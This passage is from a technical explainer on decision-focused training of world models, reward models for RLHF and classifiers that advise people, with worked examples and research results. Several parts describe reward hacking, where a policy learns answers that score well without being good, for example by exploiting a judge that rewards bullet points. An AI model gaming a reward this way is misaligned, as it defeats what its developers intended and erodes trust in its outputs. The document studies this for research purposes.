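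MuZero's loss also trains the value function, and the correction is not enough for that. Suppose the random model is perfect. When it samples the winning position, the real game still ends up in the losing position 40% of the time, so the average target for the winning position's value is 6. The average target for the losing position is also 6. A value function trained only this way would rate both positions equally, so a planner couldn't tell them apart. The correction makes the overall average right but not the value of each position. Voelcker and colleagues therefore recommend using the corrected loss for the model and training the value function separately, with a standard loss that compares each state with its own successor.

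They tested the correction on 1,000 small random environments, where it reliably gave the lowest value errors except when the environment was nearly deterministic. Correcting the MuZero-style loss clearly improved control of simulated humanoid robots but made less difference for simulated dogs. Stochastic models beat deterministic ones on the dog tasks even though the simulator has no randomness, perhaps because a stochastic model makes it harder for the policy to exploit one particular error.

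In an earlier experiment, reported in *λ-models*, Voelcker, Ahmadian and colleagues (2023) added noise to a humanoid's actions. With strong noise, a MuZero-style agent did no better than one without a value-aware loss, while the performance of an agent that trained its value function separately fell less. *λ-models* attributes this to bias in MuZero's value training. The 2025 analysis complicates this explanation because it finds no such bias for deterministic models, and *λ-models* writes out MuZero's loss for models of that kind.

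### Why developers add a prediction loss

Early in training, the value function is mostly wrong. In a game that gives its only reward at the end, it may rate every position near zero. Almost any world model then has a value-aware loss close to zero, even before it has learned anything about the game.

Developers therefore often add an auxiliary loss that makes the model predict its own next hidden state:

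‖g(φ(x), a) − φ(x′)‖²,

where φ turns an observation into a hidden state. This is a local loss, but it asks for less than predicting every pixel. It gives the model something to learn from every move, whether or not a reward follows. Voelcker and colleagues (2025) found that value-aware training was stable without it but needed it to get anywhere on the humanoid tasks.

The two losses can conflict in a random environment, because the auxiliary loss pulls a deterministic model towards the average next hidden state. Suppose an obstacle moves to the far left (−1) or the far right (+1) with equal probability. Both positions leave the road clear and have a value of 10. An obstacle in the middle (0) causes a crash, which has a value of 0. The average hidden state is 0, so the model predicts a crash even though the true average value is 10. The conflict disappears if the value is a straight-line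 function of the hidden state, but such hidden states may be hard for a network to learn.

*λ-models* also tested adding the value-aware losses to the auxiliary loss on three simulated bodies, and found a decisive gain only on the humanoid, the hardest to model. With smaller networks, the MuZero-style loss also helped consistently on the easier bodies. As with routes, training on what the decision needs helped most when the model was too simple to get everything right.

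### How to judge a world model

Many recent world models generate video, and developers often judge them by how realistic it looks. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, argue that this repeats the objective mismatch of 2020. They order tests from whether a video looks plausible to whether a model ranks policies correctly and improves decisions. Of roughly forty papers on models meant for robots and other decision-makers, only about a dozen checked the ranking of policies. Almost none measured the exploitability gap, Yu and colleagues' term for how much worse a plan does in reality than in the model used to optimise it. A planner searches for high predicted rewards, so it tends to find places where the model overestimates them, and these can exist even when the model's average error is low.

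Yu and colleagues accept that video quality is the right test for models meant to make videos, and that it sometimes goes along with usefulness for control. Other work supports their main point. *Not All Errors Matter* (2026) holds a model's total prediction error fixed and moves it between parts of the situation. Planning succeeds or fails depending on where the error falls, and error on the parts that affect the decision predicts success better than total error does. In *CivWorldBench* (2026), language models act as world models and advise an agent in a strategy game. Opus and Sol scored lower than Kimi on the main forecasting test, but their advice brought larger estimated gains. They were better at inferring hidden facts and at predicting which way an action would push events, two skills the test didn't measure.

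The disagreement partly depends on how many tasks a model has to serve. Judging a model by the decisions it feeds requires naming those decisions first, which is easy for one game with a fixed scoring system. For a general-purpose simulator, the list of decisions is endless, and Grimm and colleagues' result implies that a model fit for every policy and every value function has to be accurate about everything. Another option is to leave the model's training alone and improve how the planner selects among the model's predictions, as *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* (2026) does.

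Amad and van der Schaar (2026), in *DT²*, apply decision-focused training to *digital twins*, simulators that people use to compare plans for a real system, such as a patient. They prove that if the model family doesn't contain the truth, there is always some reward and set of policies for which the most accurate twin ranks the policies wrongly. The proof doesn't show how often this happens with policies anyone cares about. In one of their examples, a very small network has to model two quantities, one that swings widely but is irrelevant and one that barely moves but determines the reward. When trained for accuracy, the network picked the better of two policies in 20% of runs.

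Their method adds a ranking loss to the usual prediction loss:

1 − average over pairs of tanh(Δ/α)·tanh(Δ̂/α).

Δ is the difference in value between two policies, Δ̂ is the twin's estimate of it, and α sets how sharply the loss distinguishes a correct order from a wrong one. Tanh is a smooth version of the sign function, which outputs only plus or minus one, so the loss has a usable slope and pairs of nearly equal policies contribute little to it. The true values are unknown, so a separate network estimates them from recorded data.

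Across six simulated control tasks and five kinds of network, the method reduced average regret from 4.08 to 1.88 and raised prediction error by 17%. In a simulator of cancer treatment, it cut regret from 59.6 to 27.0 and raised prediction error by about 2%. These tests favour the method somewhat, because the training data came from the same policies that the twins later ranked. On 11 cancer treatment policies that were not in the twins' training data, regret still fell from 96 to 49, though each figure had a standard error of about 18.

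The network that supplies the value estimates can also rank policies by itself. Its regret was lower than the best twin's in three of the six control tasks and higher in the other three. Amad and van der Schaar argue for the twin because it shows users a full simulation. A doctor can discard the predicted course of a treatment if it is medically impossible, but couldn't detect that from a single estimated value.

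## A reward model that trains a language model

Nobody can write a formula for a good chatbot answer, so developers train a *reward model* to score answers and then train the chatbot to earn high scores. Here the component is the reward model, and the decision stage is the chatbot's entire training run. A wrong score can have wider effects than a wrong travel time on one road, because it can affect everything the finished chatbot writes.

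The usual method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). It starts with a language model that has already learned to imitate example answers. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. From many such pairs, the developer fits a reward model r(x, y), which scores answer y to prompt x. The Bradley–Terry model turns two scores into the probability that people prefer y to y′:

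P(y beats y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

A gap of 1.1 between the scores corresponds to a probability of 75%. Training minimises the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where y_w is the answer the person chose and y_l is the other one. This loss is local because it compares the scores with people's choices. It is also a strictly proper scoring rule, so with enough data and a flexible enough model, the probabilities given by the gaps match how often people prefer each answer.

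The developer then trains the language model, now called the policy π, to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the average score of the policy's answers. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model π_ref, and β sets the penalty for moving. Most developers use a *policy gradient* method, which samples answers and makes those with above-average scores more likely.

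### Accuracy and the policy that results

Developers usually judge a reward model by its ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which it scores the preferred answer higher. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested how well accuracy predicts the quality of the resulting policy. They made ten reward models by flipping different shares of the training labels. They then treated each in turn as the true reward and measured how much of the possible improvement policies achieved when optimized with the other nine. The rank correlation between accuracy and improvement was 0.61 with a policy gradient method and 0.75 with *best-of-n* selection, where the policy writes n answers and the reward model picks one. Reward models with similar accuracy still led to policies of quite different quality.

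Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, give one reason. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but policy gradient methods also need the scores to differ among the answers the policy actually writes. *Reward variance* measures this:

Var[r(x, y)], for answers y drawn from the policy.

Suppose a policy writes answers A and B about half the time each and almost never writes C. A is the best answer and C the worst.

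| | Score for A | Score for B | Score for C | Pairs ranked correctly | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model 1 | 1 | 0.98 | −1 | 3 of 3 | 0.0001 |
| Reward model 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 of 3 | 1 |

If training can adjust each answer's probability separately and there is no KL penalty, the policy moves from B to A at a speed proportional to the gap between their scores. The policy therefore learns 100 times faster from reward model 2, whose one mistake does no harm because the policy hardly ever writes C. Multiplying all of reward model 1's scores by 100 would remove the difference in speed, so Razin and colleagues put reward models on the same scale before comparing them.

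Their first theorem covers ordinary language models. The time that training needs to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3),

whatever the accuracy. Cutting the variance to a thousandth raises this minimum time tenfold. The theorem applies to the true reward as well as to the reward model's own scores. When the variance is low, the slope of the training objective is close to zero, and so are its higher derivatives, which keeps the slope from recovering quickly.

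The second theorem shows that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while training with an almost completely inaccurate one can be fast. The inaccurate model can score one good answer far above the rest and rank all the others backwards. With N possible answers, it orders only about 2/N of the pairs correctly, but the policy quickly learns to give the good answer if it already gives that answer occasionally. The proof assumes exact gradients. It also assumes that the policy has a separate adjustable number for each answer, which no real language model has.

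In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues used Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, as the policy and ArmoRM, a strong public reward model, as the ground truth. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of pairs generated by the policy and pairs from an existing dataset. They also made a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance by squeezing ArmoRM's scores together without changing their order.

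| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect order, squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

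Training with the squeezed model raised the true reward much more slowly than training with less accurate ones did. After one pass through the data, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. The second correlation is negative partly because Razin and colleagues built the squeezed model to be accurate but slow. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

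For the first couple of passes, one of the trained reward models improved the policy faster than ArmoRM did, although ArmoRM defined the true reward, but this advantage did not last. With longer training on an imperfect reward model, the true reward levels off sooner and can fall, because the policy finds answers that score well without being good. This is *reward hacking*, and more accurate reward models are usually less prone to it.

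Accuracy matters more when a reward model is used for other decisions. In best-of-n selection, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal because it gives the best answer the highest score.

### Errors that help and errors that hurt

The same research group later worked out which errors slow training down. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, start from the rate at which policy gradient training raises an answer's logit, the number that determines its probability. In the simplest case this rate is

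π(y)·(r(y) − average reward).

Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 30%, and all other answers have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.44. The best answer's logit rises at 0.01 × 1.44 ≈ 0.014 and the mediocre one's at 0.3 × 1.24 ≈ 0.37, about 26 times as fast. The policy soon writes the mediocre answer nearly every time, and training stalls. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, only the best answer scores above average, and the policy learns to write it without first settling on the mediocre one. Shang and colleagues prove that such an error can save an arbitrarily large amount of training time when the best answer starts out rare enough.

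They found a similar effect when a program, rather than a reward model, checks answers. They trained Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two constraints at once, such as starting with a verb. When one constraint was much easier than the other, giving half credit for meeting either one could teach the model only the easy one, while giving credit only for meeting both could teach it both. In some of their other runs, however, half credit worked where all-or-nothing credit failed.

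Other errors make little difference, because an answer that scores below the policy's current average generally doesn't become more likely, whatever its exact score. Shang and colleagues therefore propose a *harm-aware accuracy*, which doesn't penalize a wrong ranking if all the worse answers score below that average. They trained four language models with each of 13 reward models and compared the accuracy measures with the true gains. The harm-aware version usually predicted the gains better than ordinary accuracy, but its correlation with them stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

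Another approach is to look at the reasons for a judgement. Many recent reward models are language models that write out an assessment before choosing an answer. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two such judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which scored within a percentage point of each other on three benchmarks. Each judge was then used to train a Qwen3-8B policy. The scores the judges gave rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained by Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside tests while the one trained by RRM-32B collapsed.

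Lai and colleagues found that RRM-32B often picked the right answer for a bad reason, such as the answer's bullet points rather than its kindness to an upset user. On one benchmark, 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices came with bad reasons, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's. If a judge rewards bullet points, a policy can exploit it by adding more. Training Qwen3-14B only to choose correctly raised its accuracy from 74.1% to 75.5%, but also raised the share of its correct choices that came with bad reasons to 47%.

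Their remedy rewards the judge only when both its choice and its reason are right. The policy trained with the resulting 14B judge averaged 61.7 on eight tests, compared with 59.4 for the policy trained with a judge that had learned from choices alone, and 53.9 before RLHF. The remedy improves the reward model by making its local loss stricter, without training it on the policy's results. Across the judges they tried, the policy's performance correlated above 0.92 with how often the judge got both the choice and the reason right, but below 0.4 with the judge's accuracy. They tried only a handful of judges, though, and another language model, Gemini-3-Pro, both wrote the reference reasons and checked the judges' reasons against them.

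A judge can also choose poorly in best-of-n selection even when its scores look acceptable overall. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Over all prompts and answers, the correlation between its scores and the reference scores was 0.47, which many developers would accept. But choosing the highest-scoring answer to each prompt achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have achieved.

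Most of the agreement came from differences between prompts. If all answers to one prompt are good and all answers to another are poor, a judge can get a high correlation by giving the first group 90 and the second 40, even if its scores don't identify the better answers within either group. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27, and two thirds of the pairs had identical scores. When Landesberg asked the judge to compare two answers directly, the share of the possible improvement it achieved rose from 21% to 61% on the same pairs. These figures were inflated by 500 very easy pairs, and the benefit was less consistent when there were four answers to choose from.

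### Training the reward model on the resulting policy

If accuracy predicts so little, a developer could instead train the reward model on how well the resulting policy performs. This idea predates chatbots. *Learning Rewards to Optimize Global Performance Metrics in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qian, Weng and Tan, 2023) traces it to the *optimal reward problem*, which Singh, Sorg, Lewis and others studied. In this problem, a designer has a true reward function and an agent with limited abilities, and looks for the reward function that leads to the most true reward when the agent learns from it.

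The best reward function for training an agent need not be the true one. Suppose an agent plans only two steps ahead in a maze, and the designer cares only about reaching the exit. Until the exit is two steps away, the true reward gives the agent no reason to prefer one move over another. Rewarding each step towards the exit leads the agent out, even though the designer places no value on those steps. The reward model that for a time improved Pythia faster than ArmoRM did is a modern example of this effect.

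For a language model, the problem has two levels. Let φ be the reward model's parameters, θ the policy's parameters, and F a measure of how good a policy is. The developer wants to

maximise F(θ*(φ)) over φ,

where θ*(φ) maximises E[r_φ(x, y)] − β·KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) over θ.

This is a *bilevel* problem because each choice of φ in the outer problem requires solving the inner one. *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (2026) puts the reward parameters in the outer problem and the policy in the inner one. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the version for RLHF, in which the outer problem adjusts the reward model so that the resulting policy fits human preferences more closely.

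To see how a gradient gets from F to the reward model, take a single policy update with step size α and leave out the KL penalty:

θ′ = θ + α·Σ π(y)·r(y)·∇log π(y), summed over answers y.

The new parameters depend on the scores, so the effect of one answer's score on the outcome is

∂F/∂r(y) = α·π(y)·[∇log π(y) · ∇F(θ′)].

The bracket is positive if making answer y more likely would raise F, so outer training raises the scores of answers that the policy should write more often. Because of the factor π(y), it hardly changes the scores of answers the policy almost never writes. The slope for a route is zero almost everywhere, but this one is not, because the policy changes smoothly with the scores.

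A real training run has thousands of updates. The developer can *unroll* it, which means applying the chain rule backwards through every update. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so storing a copy for each of 1,000 updates would take 16 terabytes. The alternative is *implicit differentiation*, which developers also use for softened route planners. Here the condition to differentiate is that the slope of the inner objective J is zero, which gives

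dθ*/dφ = −(∂²J/∂θ²)^(−1) · ∂²J/∂θ∂φ.

This needs no record of the training run. But the matrix to invert has one row and one column for each policy parameter, which comes to about 6 × 10^19 entries for the same model, so developers solve the equations approximately without writing out the matrix. The formula also assumes that the policy has reached an optimum, but developers usually stop RLHF after a few passes to avoid reward hacking.

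*A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids that matrix of second derivatives. In one experiment, a policy learned from pairwise preferences to write tweets with positive sentiment. The bilevel method did substantially better than standard RLHF, which trains the reward model once and then freezes it. Both the reward model and the policy were tiny four-layer networks, so the result is weak evidence about full-size chatbots.

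The problem has an exact solution in at least one case. *From Data to Rewards* (Benechehab, Singer and colleagues, 2025) takes a trusted dataset and lets F be the probability that the trained model assigns to it. Suppose the data are one-dimensional with variance s², and the reward for a guess ŷ when the truth is y is −u(ŷ − y)². The inner problem also adds λ times the entropy of the guesses, which rewards variety. The inner optimum is then a normal distribution with variance λ/(2u). The data are most probable when this variance equals s², so the best reward has u = λ/(2s²), which penalises errors less when the data are noisier.

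### New data without a new objective

Several recent methods adapt a reward model to its policy without training it on how good that policy is. *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chu, 2026) presents MeRLa, a bilevel method that adds a learned bonus to an ordinary reward model. MeRLa trains the bonus to rank labelled pairs from 64 tasks correctly, then freezes it before policy training begins. The loss is still local because it doesn't include a policy update.

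Chu reports a large gain, from an 84.3% to a 90.8% win rate on a standard chatbot test, and argues that the bonus can't change which policy is best. The argument has a gap. The bonus is the sum of the changes from one word to the next in a quantity called the potential. Without discounting, this sum equals the potential of the complete answer minus that of the prompt. The policy chooses the complete answer, so the bonus can change which answer is best unless every complete answer has the same potential.

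Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, address a different problem. A misspecified reward model can't fit people's preferences everywhere, so it fits them best on the answers in its training data, which the starting model wrote. As the policy changes, it writes different answers, and even unlimited data from the starting model would not correct the scores for these. Ackermann and colleagues reweight the old pairs, much as ARMMAN's decision-focused training reweights old call records. Each pair's weight is

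π(y_w)·π(y_l) / (π_ref(y_w)·π_ref(y_l)).

Retraining the reward model after every policy update would take too much computing, so the method does this at intervals. It beat standard RLHF on summarisation and chatbot tasks without any new labels.

Two methods from 2026 use the policy's latest answers, again without new labels. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), the reward model also reads the policy's internal activations. After each policy update, the method takes each prompt's highest- and lowest-scoring answers and trains the reward model to rank the first above the second. It also pushes the scores of answers to the same prompt further apart, which should help counter low reward variance. Win rates on a chatbot test rose by 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points.

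*The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SAVE, a method that predicts the average score for each prompt and trains the reward model to move answers' scores further above or below that average. Average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 76.0% to 77.3%, and the win rate of the resulting policy rose from 51.7% to 54.2%. In both methods the labels come from the reward model's own scores, so if it overrates long answers, the new training pairs can reinforce that mistake.

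| Method | What the reward model's loss measures | Is there a policy update inside the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Bilevel training | Quality of the policy trained on the scores | Yes |
| Chu | Ranking of labelled pairs from many tasks | No |
| Ackermann and colleagues | Ranking of old labelled pairs, reweighted | No |
| Huang and colleagues | Ranking of new pairs labelled by its own scores | No |
| Wang and colleagues | Position of new answers relative to a predicted average score | No |

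### When the two levels become one

If the policy can represent any distribution over answers, the inner problem has an exact solution. Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, use it to derive *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), a common alternative to RLHF. The policy that maximises the average score minus the KL penalty is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

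where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the starting model gives two answers equal probability, and 75% of people prefer the first. The Bradley–Terry gap is then ln 3, and the best policy for β = 1 gives the first answer three times as often as the second, or 75% of the time. For β = 0.5 the ratio is 3² = 9, so it gives the first answer 90% of the time.

Solving the formula for the reward gives

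r(x, y) = β·log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β·log Z(x).

Every policy that gives all answers some probability is therefore the best policy for some reward function. Choosing a reward model for the sake of the policy it leads to is then the same as choosing the policy, so the outer problem no longer needs a separate reward model. The Bradley–Terry loss uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the term with Z(x) cancels. What remains is

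−log σ(β·log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β·log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)]),

which the developer minimises directly over the policy's parameters. There is no inner training run to differentiate.

DPO removes the two levels by using people's recorded choices as the outer objective. It adds no information about which answers are good beyond what the preference pairs contain. If the pairs come from the current policy instead of a fixed dataset, the policy's parameters also affect which pairs the loss covers. Wu and colleagues show that the simplified version of their problem is convex for fixed data but not when the pairs come from the current policy.

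### Who measures the policy?

Bilevel training needs F, a trustworthy measure of how good a policy is. Developers built the reward model because they had no such measure that they could apply to every answer. If they had one, they could usually train the policy on it directly.

Some tasks have a known metric of success. Qian and colleagues start from one that applies only to whole runs, such as the energy efficiency of a data centre or the result of a simulated drive. They alternate between fitting a reward network that predicts the metric and training a policy on the network's step-by-step rewards. The learned reward is useful because the metric itself comes too late to guide individual actions. Their method beat the winner of an autonomous driving competition. Benechehab and colleagues rely on a dataset whose quality they trust.

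The obvious measure for a chatbot is human judgement of the trained policy. Huang and colleagues sampled 51,200 answers in their dialogue experiment and about a million in their summarisation experiment, far too many for people to read in every run. A developer could ask people to judge only a sample, but with 400 comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, about as large as the gain from SAVE. Reducing the error to 1 point takes 2,500 comparisons, and outer training would need new ones each time the policy changed.

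Another option is to measure how well the reward model predicts people's choices between answers from the policy it trained. *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* has an outer objective of this kind. This objective still needs people's choices, and it can give a worse policy a lower loss. Suppose the reward model predicts almost perfectly when one answer is good and the other bad, and people choose at random when both are equally good or equally bad. The loss on each tie is then log 2 ≈ 0.69. A policy that always writes good answers produces only ties, so its average loss is 0.69, while a policy that writes bad answers half the time produces ties in half the pairs and has an average loss of about 0.35. The loss falls because the new data are easier to predict, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call steering.

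A stronger language model could also act as the judge. Many of the experiments above similarly used a large reward model in place of human preferences. But outer training would then favor reward models whose policies the judge overrates, which is reward hacking one level up. Landesberg's results show that even a capable judge can be poor at telling apart answers to the same prompt, and policy training depends on that ability.

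### Scores that suit only one policy

A reward model that works well for one policy may work badly for another. Razin and colleagues prove this using two reward models that score different answers highest. Training with either one is fast if the starting policy already produces that reward model's top-scoring answer fairly often, and very slow if the policy almost never does. They also trained several language models with four public reward models, and the best reward model varied from one language model to another. A developer who has fitted a reward model to one policy may have to repeat the work for the next.

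The scores also stop measuring how many people prefer each answer. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B. The Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the gap between the scores is ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41. But if F rises as the policy writes A more often, and the policy takes one update of fixed size, a wider gap always gives a higher F. Bilevel training therefore keeps widening the gap, which no longer shows whether 60% or 99% of people prefer A.

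This matters because developers also use reward models to filter data, compare chatbots and select answers. In the example, the policy trains faster when the reward model gives the mediocre answer −1 instead of its true reward of 0.8. But if the same reward model is later used to choose between that answer and a bad one with a true reward of −1, it scores both −1. Choosing between them at random gives an average reward of −0.1, while an accurate reward model would have picked the mediocre answer and got 0.8.

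A developer who trains a reward model to improve one policy therefore needs a second reward model, fitted only to people's choices, for all other uses. Shang and colleagues separated these roles in their experiments, training policies with 13 reward models and measuring the policies' quality with another.

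## A classifier that advises a person

When a classifier advises a person, such as a doctor making a diagnosis, developers can't calculate a slope through the decision stage. They can instead train the classifier using an assumed rule for when people take advice. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) uses a very simple rule.

### Accept or solve

The classifier recommends an answer and shows its confidence, which is the probability it gives that answer. The person either accepts the recommendation or ignores it and solves the case. A correct decision earns 1 point, a wrong one loses β points, and solving the case loses λ points for the effort.

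| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 1 | −β |
| Solve | 1 − λ | −β − λ |

Let a be the person's accuracy when solving, which Bansal and colleagues assume is the same for every case. They also assume that the person takes the confidence q at face value and chooses the action with the higher expected payoff. Accepting pays q − (1 − q)β on average, and solving pays a − (1 − a)β − λ. The person therefore accepts when

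q ≥ a − λ/(1 + β).

With β = 1, λ = 0.5 and a = 1, the threshold is 0.75. Even someone who never makes mistakes then accepts advice that is wrong a fifth of the time, because solving the problem themselves always loses them half a point.

Let h(y) be the probability that the classifier gives to the true answer y. The team's utility in one case is

ψ = (1 + β)·h(y) − β if the person accepts, and (1 + β)·a − β − λ if the person solves.

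The decision loss is −ψ. When the person solves a case, the classifier's answer doesn't affect ψ. A classifier that is too simple to be right everywhere can therefore give up accuracy on those cases and become more accurate and more confident on the rest.

### Higher utility on paper

Bansal and colleagues compared this loss with log loss, a local loss that penalises low probabilities for the true answer. They used two synthetic datasets and four real ones, with β = 1, λ = 0.5 and a = 1. Training from a random start made no progress because the untrained classifier was unsure about most cases. The person solved those cases, so the slope of ψ was zero, as it is for regret in route planning. They therefore started from the classifier already trained on log loss.

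They measured expected utility, the average of ψ, and counted the points the actual decisions earned under the payoff table. The linear classifiers changed as follows.

| Dataset | Accuracy with log loss | Change in accuracy | Change in expected utility | Change in counted points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario1 (synthetic) | 0.858 | −0.165 | +0.102 | +0.061 |
| Moons (synthetic) | 0.885 | −0.020 | +0.079 | −0.006 |
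| MIMIC (hospital deaths) | 0.881 | −0.004 | +0.066 | −0.035 |
| German (loans) | 0.754 | −0.015 | 0 | −0.019 |
| FICO (credit risk) | 0.729 | −0.247 | +0.013 | −0.075 |
| Recidivism (reoffending) | 0.669 | −0.170 | +0.015 | −0.020 |

The paper's text gives a smaller gain in expected utility, from 0.524 to 0.606, for Scenario1, a dataset that Bansal and colleagues designed to illustrate the idea. The counted points fell on all four real datasets, and this was also true for small neural networks.

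On FICO, the classifier learned to give low confidence on every case, so the person solved them all and earned exactly 0.5 points. With the accurate classifier, the team's counted points had averaged 0.575, so by that measure the advice was helping and training on ψ removed the benefit. Bansal and colleagues instead conclude that the accurate classifier made the team worse than the person alone, because its expected utility was 0.487.

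They cut each dataset to two features and searched exhaustively through the possible linear classifiers to find out whether poor optimisation was to blame. Expected utility rose on all six datasets, but the counted points rose only on Scenario1. A search that directly maximised the counted points gained 0.068 on Scenario1 and at most 0.007 on the real datasets.

### Confidence as a switch

The following calculation, which Bansal and colleagues do not make, uses the formula for ψ to show one reason why the two measures disagree. With the same β, λ and a, suppose a case has an 80% chance of being positive. If the classifier reports a probability q of at least 0.75 for "positive", ψ is 2q − 1 when the case is positive and 1 − 2q when it is negative. The average is 0.8(2q − 1) + 0.2(1 − 2q) = 0.6(2q − 1).

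| Reported probability | Person's action | Average ψ | Average counted points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (honest) | Accepts | 0.36 | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | Solves | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.0 | Accepts | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The honest report has the lowest ψ. Among reports that lead the person to accept, ψ is always highest at a confidence of 1.0. All reports that lead the person to solve have the same ψ. The reported confidence then serves only to determine whether the person accepts or solves.

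The formula wrongly uses h(y) as the probability that an accepted recommendation is correct. This would be right if the person answered at random, choosing "positive" 80% of the time. They would then be correct in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases. But someone who accepts the recommendation always chooses "positive" and is correct in 80% of cases.

A score proportional to the confidence in the correct answer encourages exaggeration, so it is not a proper scoring rule. Bansal and colleagues state that expected utility encourages calibrated confidence because it scores accepted recommendations in this way. The counted points are proper for this person, but they are the same for an honest 0.8 and an exaggerated 1.0.

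The same arithmetic may explain the result on FICO. An honest report of q gives an average ψ of (2q − 1)², which is above the 0.5 for solving only when q exceeds about 0.85. Honest reports between 0.75 and 0.85 therefore lower ψ, although accepting them earns more points than solving. If a linear classifier can't raise those reports to 1.0 without also becoming overconfident in less certain cases, it may do best to leave every case to the person.

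A switch is also set for one kind of person. Suppose a specialist loses λ = 0.2 points for the effort of solving a case, which raises the threshold for accepting to 0.9. In the 80% case, the specialist earns 0.8 points by solving and an average of 0.6 by accepting. An honest report of 0.8 would lead both people to the right action, but a report of 1.0 makes the specialist accept and earn 0.2 points less on average.

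### Letting the program hand over the case

In *learning to defer*, which Madras, Pitassi and Zemel introduced in 2018, the program decides who handles each case. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train a classifier h together with a rejector r, which is 1 when the case goes to the person and 0 otherwise. If m is the person's decision, the loss in each case is

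(1 − r(x))·1[h(x) ≠ y] + r(x)·1[m ≠ y],

where 1[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if not. This loss moves in jumps, so Mozannar and Sontag use a surrogate that treats "hand over" as one more possible answer:

−log p(y) − 1[m = y]·log p(hand over).

Suppose a case has an 80% chance of being positive, and the person gets 90% of such cases right. The surrogate is lowest when the classifier assigns "positive", "negative" and "hand over" probabilities in the ratio 0.8 : 0.2 : 0.9, or about 42%, 11% and 47%. "Hand over" has the highest probability, so the case goes to the person. Training needs only a record of the person's past decisions, not a theory of when people trust advice.

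The surrogate is *consistent*, which means that minimising it over all possible functions also minimises the true loss. That guarantee doesn't cover a limited model family. *Who Should Predict?* (2023) proposes a surrogate with a further guarantee that minimising it within the family finds a classifier and rejector that together make no errors, if such a pair exists there. According to *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), the early surrogates lack this property.

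Giving each case to either the program or the person can waste information. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) constructs an example in which every division of the cases gives 50% accuracy, while a model that combines its own data with what the expert knows does better. This can happen when the program sees one test result, the doctor sees another, and a treatment is safe only if the two match.

Learning to defer also assumes that people's accuracy doesn't depend on the mix of cases they receive. In a user study in *Too Much of the Same* (2026), participants were less accurate on whichever class made up most of their cases. The evidence isn't conclusive, but if the effect is real, changing the rejector also changes the human accuracy it was trained on.

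Still, dividing cases well between the program and people may provide most of the benefit. In an online fact-checking experiment, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that the best policy let the program decide when it was confident and gave people the uncertain cases along with its prediction. Showing people the prediction added a negligible amount to the benefit of dividing the cases.

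### Too many suggestions or too few

Developers can also tune advice to how much each kind of error matters to the person, without training on a decision loss. Xu, Lien and Höllerer tested this in *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task* (2023) with 78 professional annotators who marked faces in videos so that software could blur them. One group worked without suggestions. The second got suggestions from a "restrained" program that kept only detections with a confidence of at least 0.8, and the third from a "zealous" one that kept almost everything above 0.01 and then removed duplicates and very short tracks.

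Xu and colleagues measured quality by the F1 score, which combines the share of marked boxes that contain real faces with the share of real faces that have a box.

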